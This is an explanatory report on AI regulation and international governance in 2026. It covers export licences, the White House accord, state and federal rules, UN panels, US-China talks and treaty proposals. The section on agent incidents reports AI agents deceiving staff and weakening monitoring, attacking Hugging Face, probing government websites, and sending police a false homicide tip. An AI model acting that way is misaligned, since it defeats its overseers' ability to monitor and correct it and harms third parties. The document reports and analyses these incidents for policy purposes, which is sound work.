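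The same month, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to require licences for exporting certain Anthropic models, and allowed their release to selected partners. The restriction on foreign access to Fable 5 was temporary, but Kahn reports that it led the British government to study how much Britain would suffer if it lost access to American models.

An export licence is binding, and violating one can be a crime. No other federal AI measure has restricted a frontier model so directly. But export law governs who abroad may receive a technology, so it did not require Anthropic to make the model safer for Americans and would not have stopped the company from using it in its own offices.

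The government also published little about what would trigger such a restriction, so another developer could not easily tell whether its next model would need a licence. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a pattern of company-specific interventions outside the normal rulemaking process. The White House controlled particular companies even though it opposed regulation in principle. This approach can cause the delay and uncertainty that critics of regulation usually warn about, without giving the public a rule that a court could enforce.

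### The agent incidents and the trade commission

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Over the following months, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also hacked or probed government websites in the United States and Australia. In October, Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

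Both companies disclosed these incidents, but American law may not have required them to report the most serious one. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

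On 20 October, OpenAI reported that agents doing ordinary coding work inside the company had tried to deceive staff and had taken steps to weaken its monitoring systems. California required a report only if that behaviour was dangerous enough, and the company makes the first judgement about that. The European Commission applied a broader reporting duty when it concluded that OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident in May.

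OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model. No American authority ordered the pause or had to approve the release.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation under its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the incidents and the companies' safeguards and marketing, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The companies must comply with these demands, whereas the reviews are voluntary. But the FTC's role is to protect consumers, and a company that is truthful with its customers can still lose control of a model.

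Florida is making bolder use of the courts by seeking an order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If it succeeds, a court will have restricted AI development before a catastrophe, which seemed unlikely after how judges responded to the collider cases.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control:

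1. The company monitors its models during training and use, so that they do not help with biological or chemical attacks or break into computers.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. Outside auditors assess the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that managers act on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes similar objections from two specialists in AI law. Kimberlee Weatherall pointed out that the accord sets no consequences for a breach, and Luiza Jarovsky noted that it never defines terms such as "robust internal controls".

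The pact's wording supports Wheeler. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that screens foreign investment points out that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers. He would have replaced those words with "will". The only thing the companies say they will do is meet regularly to establish standards.

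Defenders of the accord can reasonably argue that the companies could start at once, whereas Congress had passed nothing. Sanger notes that the accord goes beyond the 2023 pledges in one respect, because the companies agreed to include outside experts in their development process who can raise the alarm. The accord also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

A voluntary promise may also have legal effects. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* argued that the 2023 pledges, because they are public, give the FTC evidence it can use against a company. Schildkraut (2026) suggests in *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care* that if a model injures someone, the victim's lawyer could point to the four layers as the care a reasonable developer takes.

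A negligence claim looks more promising than a deception claim. A company can't easily be accused of deception for breaking a promise that it phrased as a belief about what companies should do. A negligence case doesn't need a broken promise, and evidence that six large companies endorsed the same precautions might well persuade a jury. But somebody must usually suffer harm before the case begins, so the accord adds something to ordinary liability while leaving the main gap from 2022 open.

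### Federal steps from October to December

In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It must coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, by February 2027. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the force used its first meeting to ask the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The force also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Congress has not given it the power to punish companies that refuse.

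On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. The practices include limiting an agent's access to networks and tools and keeping monitoring systems out of its reach. They are a sensible response to the summer's incidents, and specific enough that Congress or a state could turn them into legal requirements without much extra work.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it will coordinate prosecutions for the misuse of AI and write guidance on how to judge companies' compliance efforts. It will also take over the work of the department's January task force, which Trump's 2025 order set up to challenge state AI laws. The same officials may therefore pursue AI developers for unlawful conduct while suing states over laws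 that regulate those developers.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. The rule may slow China's AI companies, but it does not address the safety of American models.

In early December the companies gave the White House dates for carrying out the accord. They promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The oversight committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether the companies are keeping to the accord. These promises are easier to check than the original text, since the public will soon know whether the companies have hired auditors. The dates don't settle what the auditors may see and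 publish, which matters more.

### Sacks, Amodei and the licensing agency

The most public argument over federal regulation took place in August 2026 between David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In Kahn's account, Sacks said that a federal agency for AI would resemble the DMV, the office that issues driving licences and is notorious for its queues. He argued that models would wait for tests and approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. He also accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only a company like itself could easily meet.

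Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, for example by exempting companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level. He expected AI to concentrate economic power, but because of the cost of computing power, not because of regulation.

The history of GM crops gives some support to Sacks's warning about queues, since approval took years and cost companies millions of dollars. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a process ended, and few start-ups could pay for it. If Congress created a licensing agency without strict deadlines, it could easily cause the queues he warns about.

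The laws that states have passed do not make companies wait for approval before releasing a model. Under SB 53, a company can publish its framework and release a model on the same day. The administration's voluntary review lasts at most 30 days, so officials can examine a model without delaying it for years. The administration shared Sacks's dislike of regulation, yet its temporary restriction on Fable 5 probably interfered more with Anthropic's business than SB 53 did.

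The argument from the race with China is partly right. Chinese companies need official approval to launch a public chatbot, but not to train a model or use it internally. An American licence for training would therefore impose a constraint that Chinese developers do not face. An American duty to report accidents would take much less time, so the race with China is a weak argument against it.

Amodei is right that a law can exempt small companies, since California's does. A start-up with $50 million in revenue does not have to publish a safety framework even if it trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. But DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of that computation, so the law would not cover a small American company that built a similar model at all, whatever the model could do. Exempting small companies therefore leaves a regulatory gap if dangerous models become cheap to build, and Newsom vetoed SB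 1047 over much the same problem.

Exemptions also don't help a company just above the revenue threshold. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million. A developer with $600 million in revenue would spend about 0.8 percent of its revenue on the audit, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01 percent. A single threshold leaves larger companies with this advantage, which legislators could reduce by making the duties grow with revenue.

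A leaked draft of the federal bill Anthropic proposed in October would require registered outside evaluators to assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours, according to a summary by Lau and colleagues. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a court that there was a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The draft would also preempt SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the bill could make dangerous models harder to stop than under current law. Anthropic promised to revise the preemption clause and reconsider the thresholds.

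The draft is far from the strict licensing system that Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting. It also seems unlikely that it would have slowed frontier companies much, which Amodei says Anthropic's proposals do. Large developers have an interest in a single lenient national law, and the draft would have come fairly close to providing one.

### The five questions and the new Congress

The table compares the strictest state law already in force with the voluntary federal arrangements.

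| Question | California, SB 53, December 2026 | Federal accord and reviews, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule cover? | Catastrophic risks from models above 10^26 FLOP | The signatories' frontier models, and any model a developer submits for review |
| At what stage? | From the start of training, including internal use | Training and use; reviews come before release |
| What must the company do? | Publish and follow its own safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents | Nothing that a court can enforce; the companies have promised controls and audits |
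| Who checks? | The state receives reports and the attorney general can sue; no compulsory audit | Company teams, hired auditors and a board committee; federal agencies for submitted models |
| What follows a breach? | Up to $1 million per violation | No penalty under the accord; the FTC can act against deception |

In 2022, AI developers in California had almost no AI rules to follow. They now have a binding duty to consider catastrophic harm before it occurs, but they still choose their own tests and decide how much risk is acceptable. No American authority has a specific power to stop them from training or releasing a model on the grounds that it is too dangerous.

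The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A separate bill would ban superintelligence. Neither had become law by early December, and in September Republican senators had blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills.

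The November elections made legislation more likely. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need Republican votes, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Trahan may go ahead with her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the end of November. The bill might be stronger without him, but she would lose the Republican co-author who could help it pass the Senate and avoid a veto.

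## International AI panels and summits

California can fine a developer in San Francisco but has little power over one in Hangzhou. To deal with AI across borders, governments have set up scientific panels, summits and one treaty, several of them modelled on climate institutions. None of them can order a developer to do anything. They have also influenced governments less than the climate panel that served as their model, partly because no AI treaty uses their findings.

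### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does no research of its own. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988 to tell governments what published research shows, and 195 governments now belong to it. An assessment goes through four stages:

1. Member governments commission the report and agree on its outline.
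2. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau chooses the authors, who work without pay.
3. The authors assess published research and revise their drafts after comments from outside experts and governments. The 234 authors of the 2021 volume on physical science cited more than 14,000 works and received over 78,000 comments.
4. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They need consensus, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters.

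In the last stage, governments approve every sentence of the summary, which lets them remove what embarrasses them. In 2014 delegates cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although these stayed in the full report. But a government that has approved a summary can't easily dispute the science afterwards. Some still try, as in December 2018, when the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier.

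The IPCC completed six assessments between 1990 and 2023, five to eight years apart. The first helped persuade the UN to open negotiations on the 1992 climate convention. The second found "a discernible human influence on global climate" two years before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol. At the Paris conference, governments asked for a special report on 1.5°C of warming, which the IPCC finished in less than three years. The report found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to limit warming to that level, and many countries then adopted that date as a target.

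The IPCC also writes the methods that countries use to count their emissions. This work attracts little attention, but Britain's promise to cut emissions by 68 percent would mean much less if every country could choose its own method. However, the panel's reports have not made governments act. The US Senate voted against the likely terms of the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, after the panel had published two assessments.

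### Two panels for AI

Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) reports that the G7 group of rich democracies rejected the proposal in 2019 and that negotiations moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The resulting Global Partnership on AI started in 2020, never gained the IPCC's standing, and merged into the OECD's own AI work in 2024.

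The International AI Safety Report came out of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers who comment on the drafts. Bengio and the writers decide what the text says, and they make no policy recommendations.

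The first full edition of Bengio's International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, which is Collingridge's dilemma applied to AI. The report found that experts disagreed widely about loss of control, with some considering it implausible and others likely. The IPCC could tell governments that scientists agreed on the cause of warming, but experts have no comparable agreement on loss of control, the most serious risk the report covers.

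The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the panel to the New Delhi summit as a way to give governments facts they can trust and share, according to Common Dreams (2026).

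| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess climate science, impacts and responses | Assess the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Membership | 195 governments, which nominate authors | About 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years |
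| Government control of the text | Approval of the summary line by line | Comments on drafts | None; the General Assembly appoints the members |
| Frequency | Every five to eight years, plus special reports | About once a year, plus short updates | Once a year, plus briefs on particular subjects |
| Link to decisions | Climate treaties draw on its reports and counting methods | AI summits | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
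| Reports | Six assessments | An interim report in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, and updates in October and November 2025 | First annual report scheduled for July 2026 |

The AI panels are more independent than the IPCC, but a government faces few consequences for ignoring a report it never approved. The United States did not back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Both AI panels report to meetings where governments discuss AI, whereas the IPCC reports to governments that have treaty duties to make climate plans and count their emissions.

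### Speed and access to evidence

A six-year reporting cycle would be far too long for advanced AI, and even a yearly one is slow. The February 2026 edition of Bengio's report came out five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a minister relying on it that summer would have found no account of one of the year's most important incidents.

An AI panel can publish short updates between editions, as Bengio's did twice in late 2025, and concentrate on questions that outlast a particular model, such as how reliable safety tests are. Much of the IPCC's delay comes from its rounds of comments and from government approval, which the AI panels have shortened or dropped. They lost some authority by doing so, but it was probably the right choice, because a summary that took six years to agree would describe outdated systems.

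The objection that companies hold the key evidence is harder to answer. Climate scientists can measure the air without an oil company's permission, and they detected the illegal production of CFC-11 that way, but outside researchers cannot test an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access. An AI panel that assesses published research, as the IPCC does, therefore sees mostly what developers have chosen to publish and outsiders' tests of released models.

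Government testing institutes partly fill this gap. Britain and the United States each announced one around the time of the Bletchley summit, and developers have since given them early access to some models. The European Commission can also demand documents. But the American reviews are voluntary and the tests are classified, and the Commission cannot freely pass a company's trade secrets to a panel. A panel could recommend that governments require developers to publish certain results, but each government would have to pass the law itself. Neither AI panel can demand data, so the objection still applies.

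### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration imposed no duties, but it was important because rival governments endorsed the same description of the danger.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, made more specific promises. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. There was no penalty for breaking these promises, but they served as an early model for binding rules. California later made safety frameworks a legal requirement, and the EU's Code of Practice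 is built around one.

The Paris summit in February 2025 shifted the emphasis to investment and public benefit. About 60 countries supported its closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. At the New Delhi summit a year later, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and objected to bureaucracies and centralised control. The next day the United States joined more than 80 countries in endorsing the summit's declaration. The declaration contained little that Kratsios had objected to, since it listed voluntary initiatives and created no body with authority.

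The number of signatures has grown since the Bletchley summit, while attention to catastrophic risk has shrunk. That would be a poor record for a treaty negotiation. The summits have worked somewhat better as a place for governments and companies to try out commitments that legislators may later adopt, though nearly all of that success came from the first two meetings.

### The Council of Europe convention

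The only binding treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to come into force.

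The treaty requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. They must identify and reduce risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. For private companies not acting for the state, each government can either apply the treaty's duties or address the risks by "other appropriate measures", a choice American negotiators wanted. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt national security. It also excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights.

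The treaty therefore changes little for frontier developers. A government could ratify it, leave its law on private companies mostly unchanged, and report this to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose a fine. The convention also sets no standard for testing a model's dangerous capabilities. Like the 1992 climate convention, it could support stricter protocols later, but its subject is human rights, and a treaty on runaway or weaponised AI would need many provisions that it lacks.

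### The G20 principles

Ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and the EU, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026 and adopted the *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The text never mentions AI by name. Under the principles, governments should apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate and limit new regulation to matters existing law cannot adequately address. They should also weigh the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", which is in tension with the precautionary principle. International cooperation is to be voluntary, and each country keeps control of its own policy.

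The G20 principles constrain legislatures less than the headlines suggested. The official text says new rules should "address gaps rather than duplicating existing protections", which a government could quote in support of a law on frontier models that addresses the gap around catastrophic risk. The text does not go as far as TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), which describes the principles as favouring rules about demonstrated harms over rules about hypothetical ones.

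The G20's emphasis in its work on AI changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 a G20 task force stressed global AI governance with meaningful participation by developing countries. In 2026 the ministers addressed AI in a companion statement, which acknowledges the importance of international cooperation but focuses on jobs, productivity and prosperity (G20, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, used the occasion to warn that attacks by rogue models would require governments to coordinate closely. She added that it is "not easy to agree among so many different countries", according to Bloomberg's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

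### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, which have the most capable models, have begun direct talks on AI. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first session took place during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account.

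The White House calls the US-China talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's foreign ministry calls them an AI dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, wants to share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. China has said publicly only that the talks cover risks and benefits.

The incident channel is the most practical part. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. If an American company's AI agents broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, the company would first have to notice and tell the US government, although no federal law penalises it for not reporting the break-in. American officials would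 then have to decide whether it was serious enough to report to China. Chinese officials might already have traced the attack to an American address and concluded that it was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, warns of this kind of misreading. In genetic engineering, the Cartagena Protocol already obliges a country to warn its neighbours about an escaped organism.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from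 the talks included the agreement. Nobody has defined a "major" operation, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

China's summary of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. The governments then confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi also expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Regular meetings are worth having even without results, because officials who know each other are more likely to call each other in a crisis, but the meetings should not be counted as regulation. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that same week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist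 regulation" of AI.

### What the arrangement requires

| Question | Panels, summits and G20 principles | Council of Europe convention, once in force | US-China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | AI in general; the UN panel leaves out military uses | Effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Serious incidents, advanced models and, according to Bessent, military decisions |
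| At what stage? | No fixed stage | Throughout a system's life, with most research left out | Mainly after an incident |
| What must the parties do? | Nothing binding | Governments must assess and reduce risks and provide remedies | Alert each other, with no published threshold |
| Who checks? | Nobody | National oversight bodies and a conference of the parties | Nobody outside the two governments |
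| What follows a breach? | Criticism | Discussion among the parties; penalties only under national law | No agreed consequence |

International law now covers AI to some extent, but it barely addresses the catastrophic risks of frontier models. No international rule requires anyone to test a model or report a dangerous result.

### One central body or many

People who find these panels and summits inadequate often propose replacing them with a single international organisation for AI. Cihon and colleagues assessed the idea using the history of trade and environmental treaties, and found arguments for and against it.

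Having many separate bodies has caused problems in environmental law. No single body had authority over both the ozone and the climate treaties, so their conflict over HFCs lasted until the Kigali Amendment. A similar conflict could arise over AI if one organisation promoted open models to help poorer countries while another tried to keep dangerous models from spreading. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements have also added to the treaty fatigue that Wilson and Baum warned of. World trade, by contrast, has one dominant organisation, whose rules are powerful enough that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of breaching them.

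One argument against a central body is that negotiating it could take years. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and about eight more to enter into force. Trade talks took longer as more countries joined. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut, while the 125 parties to the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be especially slow because a few states hold most of the technology and companies know more about it than governments do. Another argument is that if an industry captures the body or its mandate goes out of date, there may be no other institution to take over, and its failure can discredit later attempts.

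International agreements also rarely combine nearly universal membership with strict demands. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement gave up strict demands partly to include the United States, which has now left it twice. The New Delhi declaration reflected the same trade-off to a lesser degree.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. The climate record supports this. One central body assesses climate science, while the rules come from several treaties and many national laws. The most effective of those treaties, the Montreal Protocol, covers a narrow list of chemicals. This suggests that governments could centralise the work of counting AI incidents and assessing evidence long before they agree on central rules. Agreeing on a definition of a serious incident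 would be an easy first step.

In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) adds that arguments over centralisation can be proxies for other political disputes. Events in 2026 support this. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, where it can count on support from many developing countries. The United States voted against the UN's panel, then used its G20 presidency to obtain principles that leave regulation to each state. International lawyers call this forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues think it can sometimes be useful, but here it has mostly let each power support the body that places the fewest demands on it.

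## Proposals to pause, ban or control advanced AI by treaty

No international rule limits what an AI company may build. Critics have proposed temporary halts, bans on the most capable systems, and treaties that would let development continue under inspection. The treaty proposals contain most of the practical detail, but they depend on verification methods that rival governments have never tried on AI.

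### From Asilomar to the 2023 letter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. They drew up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of participants. The principles include cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on systems that can improve or copy themselves. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI signed them. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 2018.

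NIH could turn the biologists' statement into rules because it funded much of their research. No agency had similar power over AI companies.

In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter whose signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories cited human cloning and heritable genome editing as precedents for pausing a technology. They wanted developers and outside experts to write shared safety rules during the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

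No major AI developer paused development. Elon Musk signed the letter but announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Genetic engineering was also a weaker precedent than it looked, because He Jiankui had edited human embryos despite calls for restraint.

The signatories had several disadvantages compared with the biologists of 1974. Most of them did not run a frontier laboratory, so they were asking other people to stop. A company that paused alone could lose its market, not just the few months of work that a biologist lost by pausing. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used for GPT-4, so a competitor could not tell exactly when it had passed the proposed limit. No one had the job of writing the safety rules or deciding when they were good enough.

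### Pacing instead of pausing

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published another open letter, calling on governments to "pace" frontier development. This time, as in 1974, some of the people doing the work asked for limits on it. Fist, Khan and colleagues examine the idea in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They see real evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this automation will speed up gains in AI's capabilities or whether it will cause severe risks.

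Fist and colleagues propose a version of pacing in which the government would first specify the point at which automated research is likely to become dangerous. A company that passed that point would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. For now they recommend preparations that would cost little if the danger never appeared, such as giving the government better information and developing verification technology.

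Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, the evaluators would have access like that of employees, so they could check a company's safety practices and report misbehaviour by its models. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordination on speed is harder, partly because an agreement among competitors to slow down could break competition law unless a government authorises it.

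| Question | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Open letter, 2023 | Pacing, as Fist and colleagues propose | Amodei's essay, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | Leading biologists in the field | Mostly people outside the frontier developers | Policy researchers, responding to AI company employees | The head of a frontier developer |
| Who must stop or slow down? | Scientists planning two types of experiment | Anyone training a model more powerful than GPT-4 | Developers whose automated research passes a danger point | Frontier developers together |
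| For how long? | Until a meeting early the next year | At least six months | No fixed period | No fixed period |
| When does work resume? | When scientists agree on safeguards | When shared safety rules are in place | Most work never stops | Work continues at a slower pace |

The 1974 halt was the strictest of these for the work it covered, but it covered very little. The pacing proposals don't demand a complete stop, as the 2023 letter did, so companies can more easily accept them and more easily claim to be following them. A slowdown can be measured only against an estimate of how fast development would otherwise have gone. OpenAI's own pause in September 2026 was more clearly defined, but the company alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

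Many Americans would support a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. josefely argues that one country cannot solve the problem by slowing down alone, because its developers would lose ground while their foreign rivals continued.

### Bans on superintelligence

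In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. To be effective, such a ban would need a workable definition of superintelligence, an agency that can apply it, and penalties large enough to matter to some of the world's richest companies.

Defining which systems to ban is probably the hardest of these problems. A regulator has to decide before training whether a model would qualify, and even its developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do. If the regulator waits for proof, the banned system will already exist. A law that uses training compute as a proxy for capability also covers models that are large but harmless.

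An agency could police a dangerous activity more easily than an ability that AI systems might gain in the future. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), writing as head of the Future of Life Institute, calls for every country to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He would also require companies to obtain one licence before developing a model and another before releasing it, and make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. Regulators would still have to decide how much AI assistance counts as recursive self-improvement, since programmers already use AI for parts of their ordinary work.

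Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the 2023 letter, objects that a permanent ban is too broad. It would still apply if researchers later learned to control the systems it covers. The scientists and political figures who called for a prohibition in October 2025 partly avoided this problem by asking for it to last only until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe, and strong public support for building it. This is a moratorium with no fixed end date, but safety research alone could not end it because public support is also required. The same difficulty has kept the dispute over heritable genome editing open.

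A ban in one country would not bind the others. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues for an international ban in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Member states would forbid the development of superintelligence at home and respond to non-members with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He thinks they could detect violations because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The largest data centres also use as much power as a small city and are visible in satellite images.

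Miotti believes states would join because no country wants anyone, itself included, to build something that could overpower every government. This is true if superintelligence is uncontrollable, but a government that trusts its own engineers to control it would want to build it first. Miotti also cites the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 as evidence that difficult agreements can work. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been less successful, since India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built them after 1945. If Miotti is right about superintelligence, one such failure might be enough for it to overpower every government.

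A ban in the United States would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the numerical values that training produces. They also think that classifying AI research as secret would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely accept. A law against training certain models would therefore be easier to defend in court than a law against publishing how to train them.

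### A conditional treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals for international agreements and combined parts of them into a "conditional AI safety treaty". Development could continue on condition that inspectors found the risks acceptable. The treaty would work roughly as follows:

1. Government AI safety institutes set a level of training compute above which the treaty applies, and revise it as technology changes.
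2. The institutes test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development. They can examine its inner workings as well as its answers.
3. If they decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, its government must make sure that development pauses.
4. Auditors, who may come from accredited private companies, check whether the developer protects its models from theft and manages risk properly.
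5. Companies that rent out computing power identify their customers and report how much they use.
6. Governments verify all this through chip sales, customs records, remote monitoring of data centres, and inspections.

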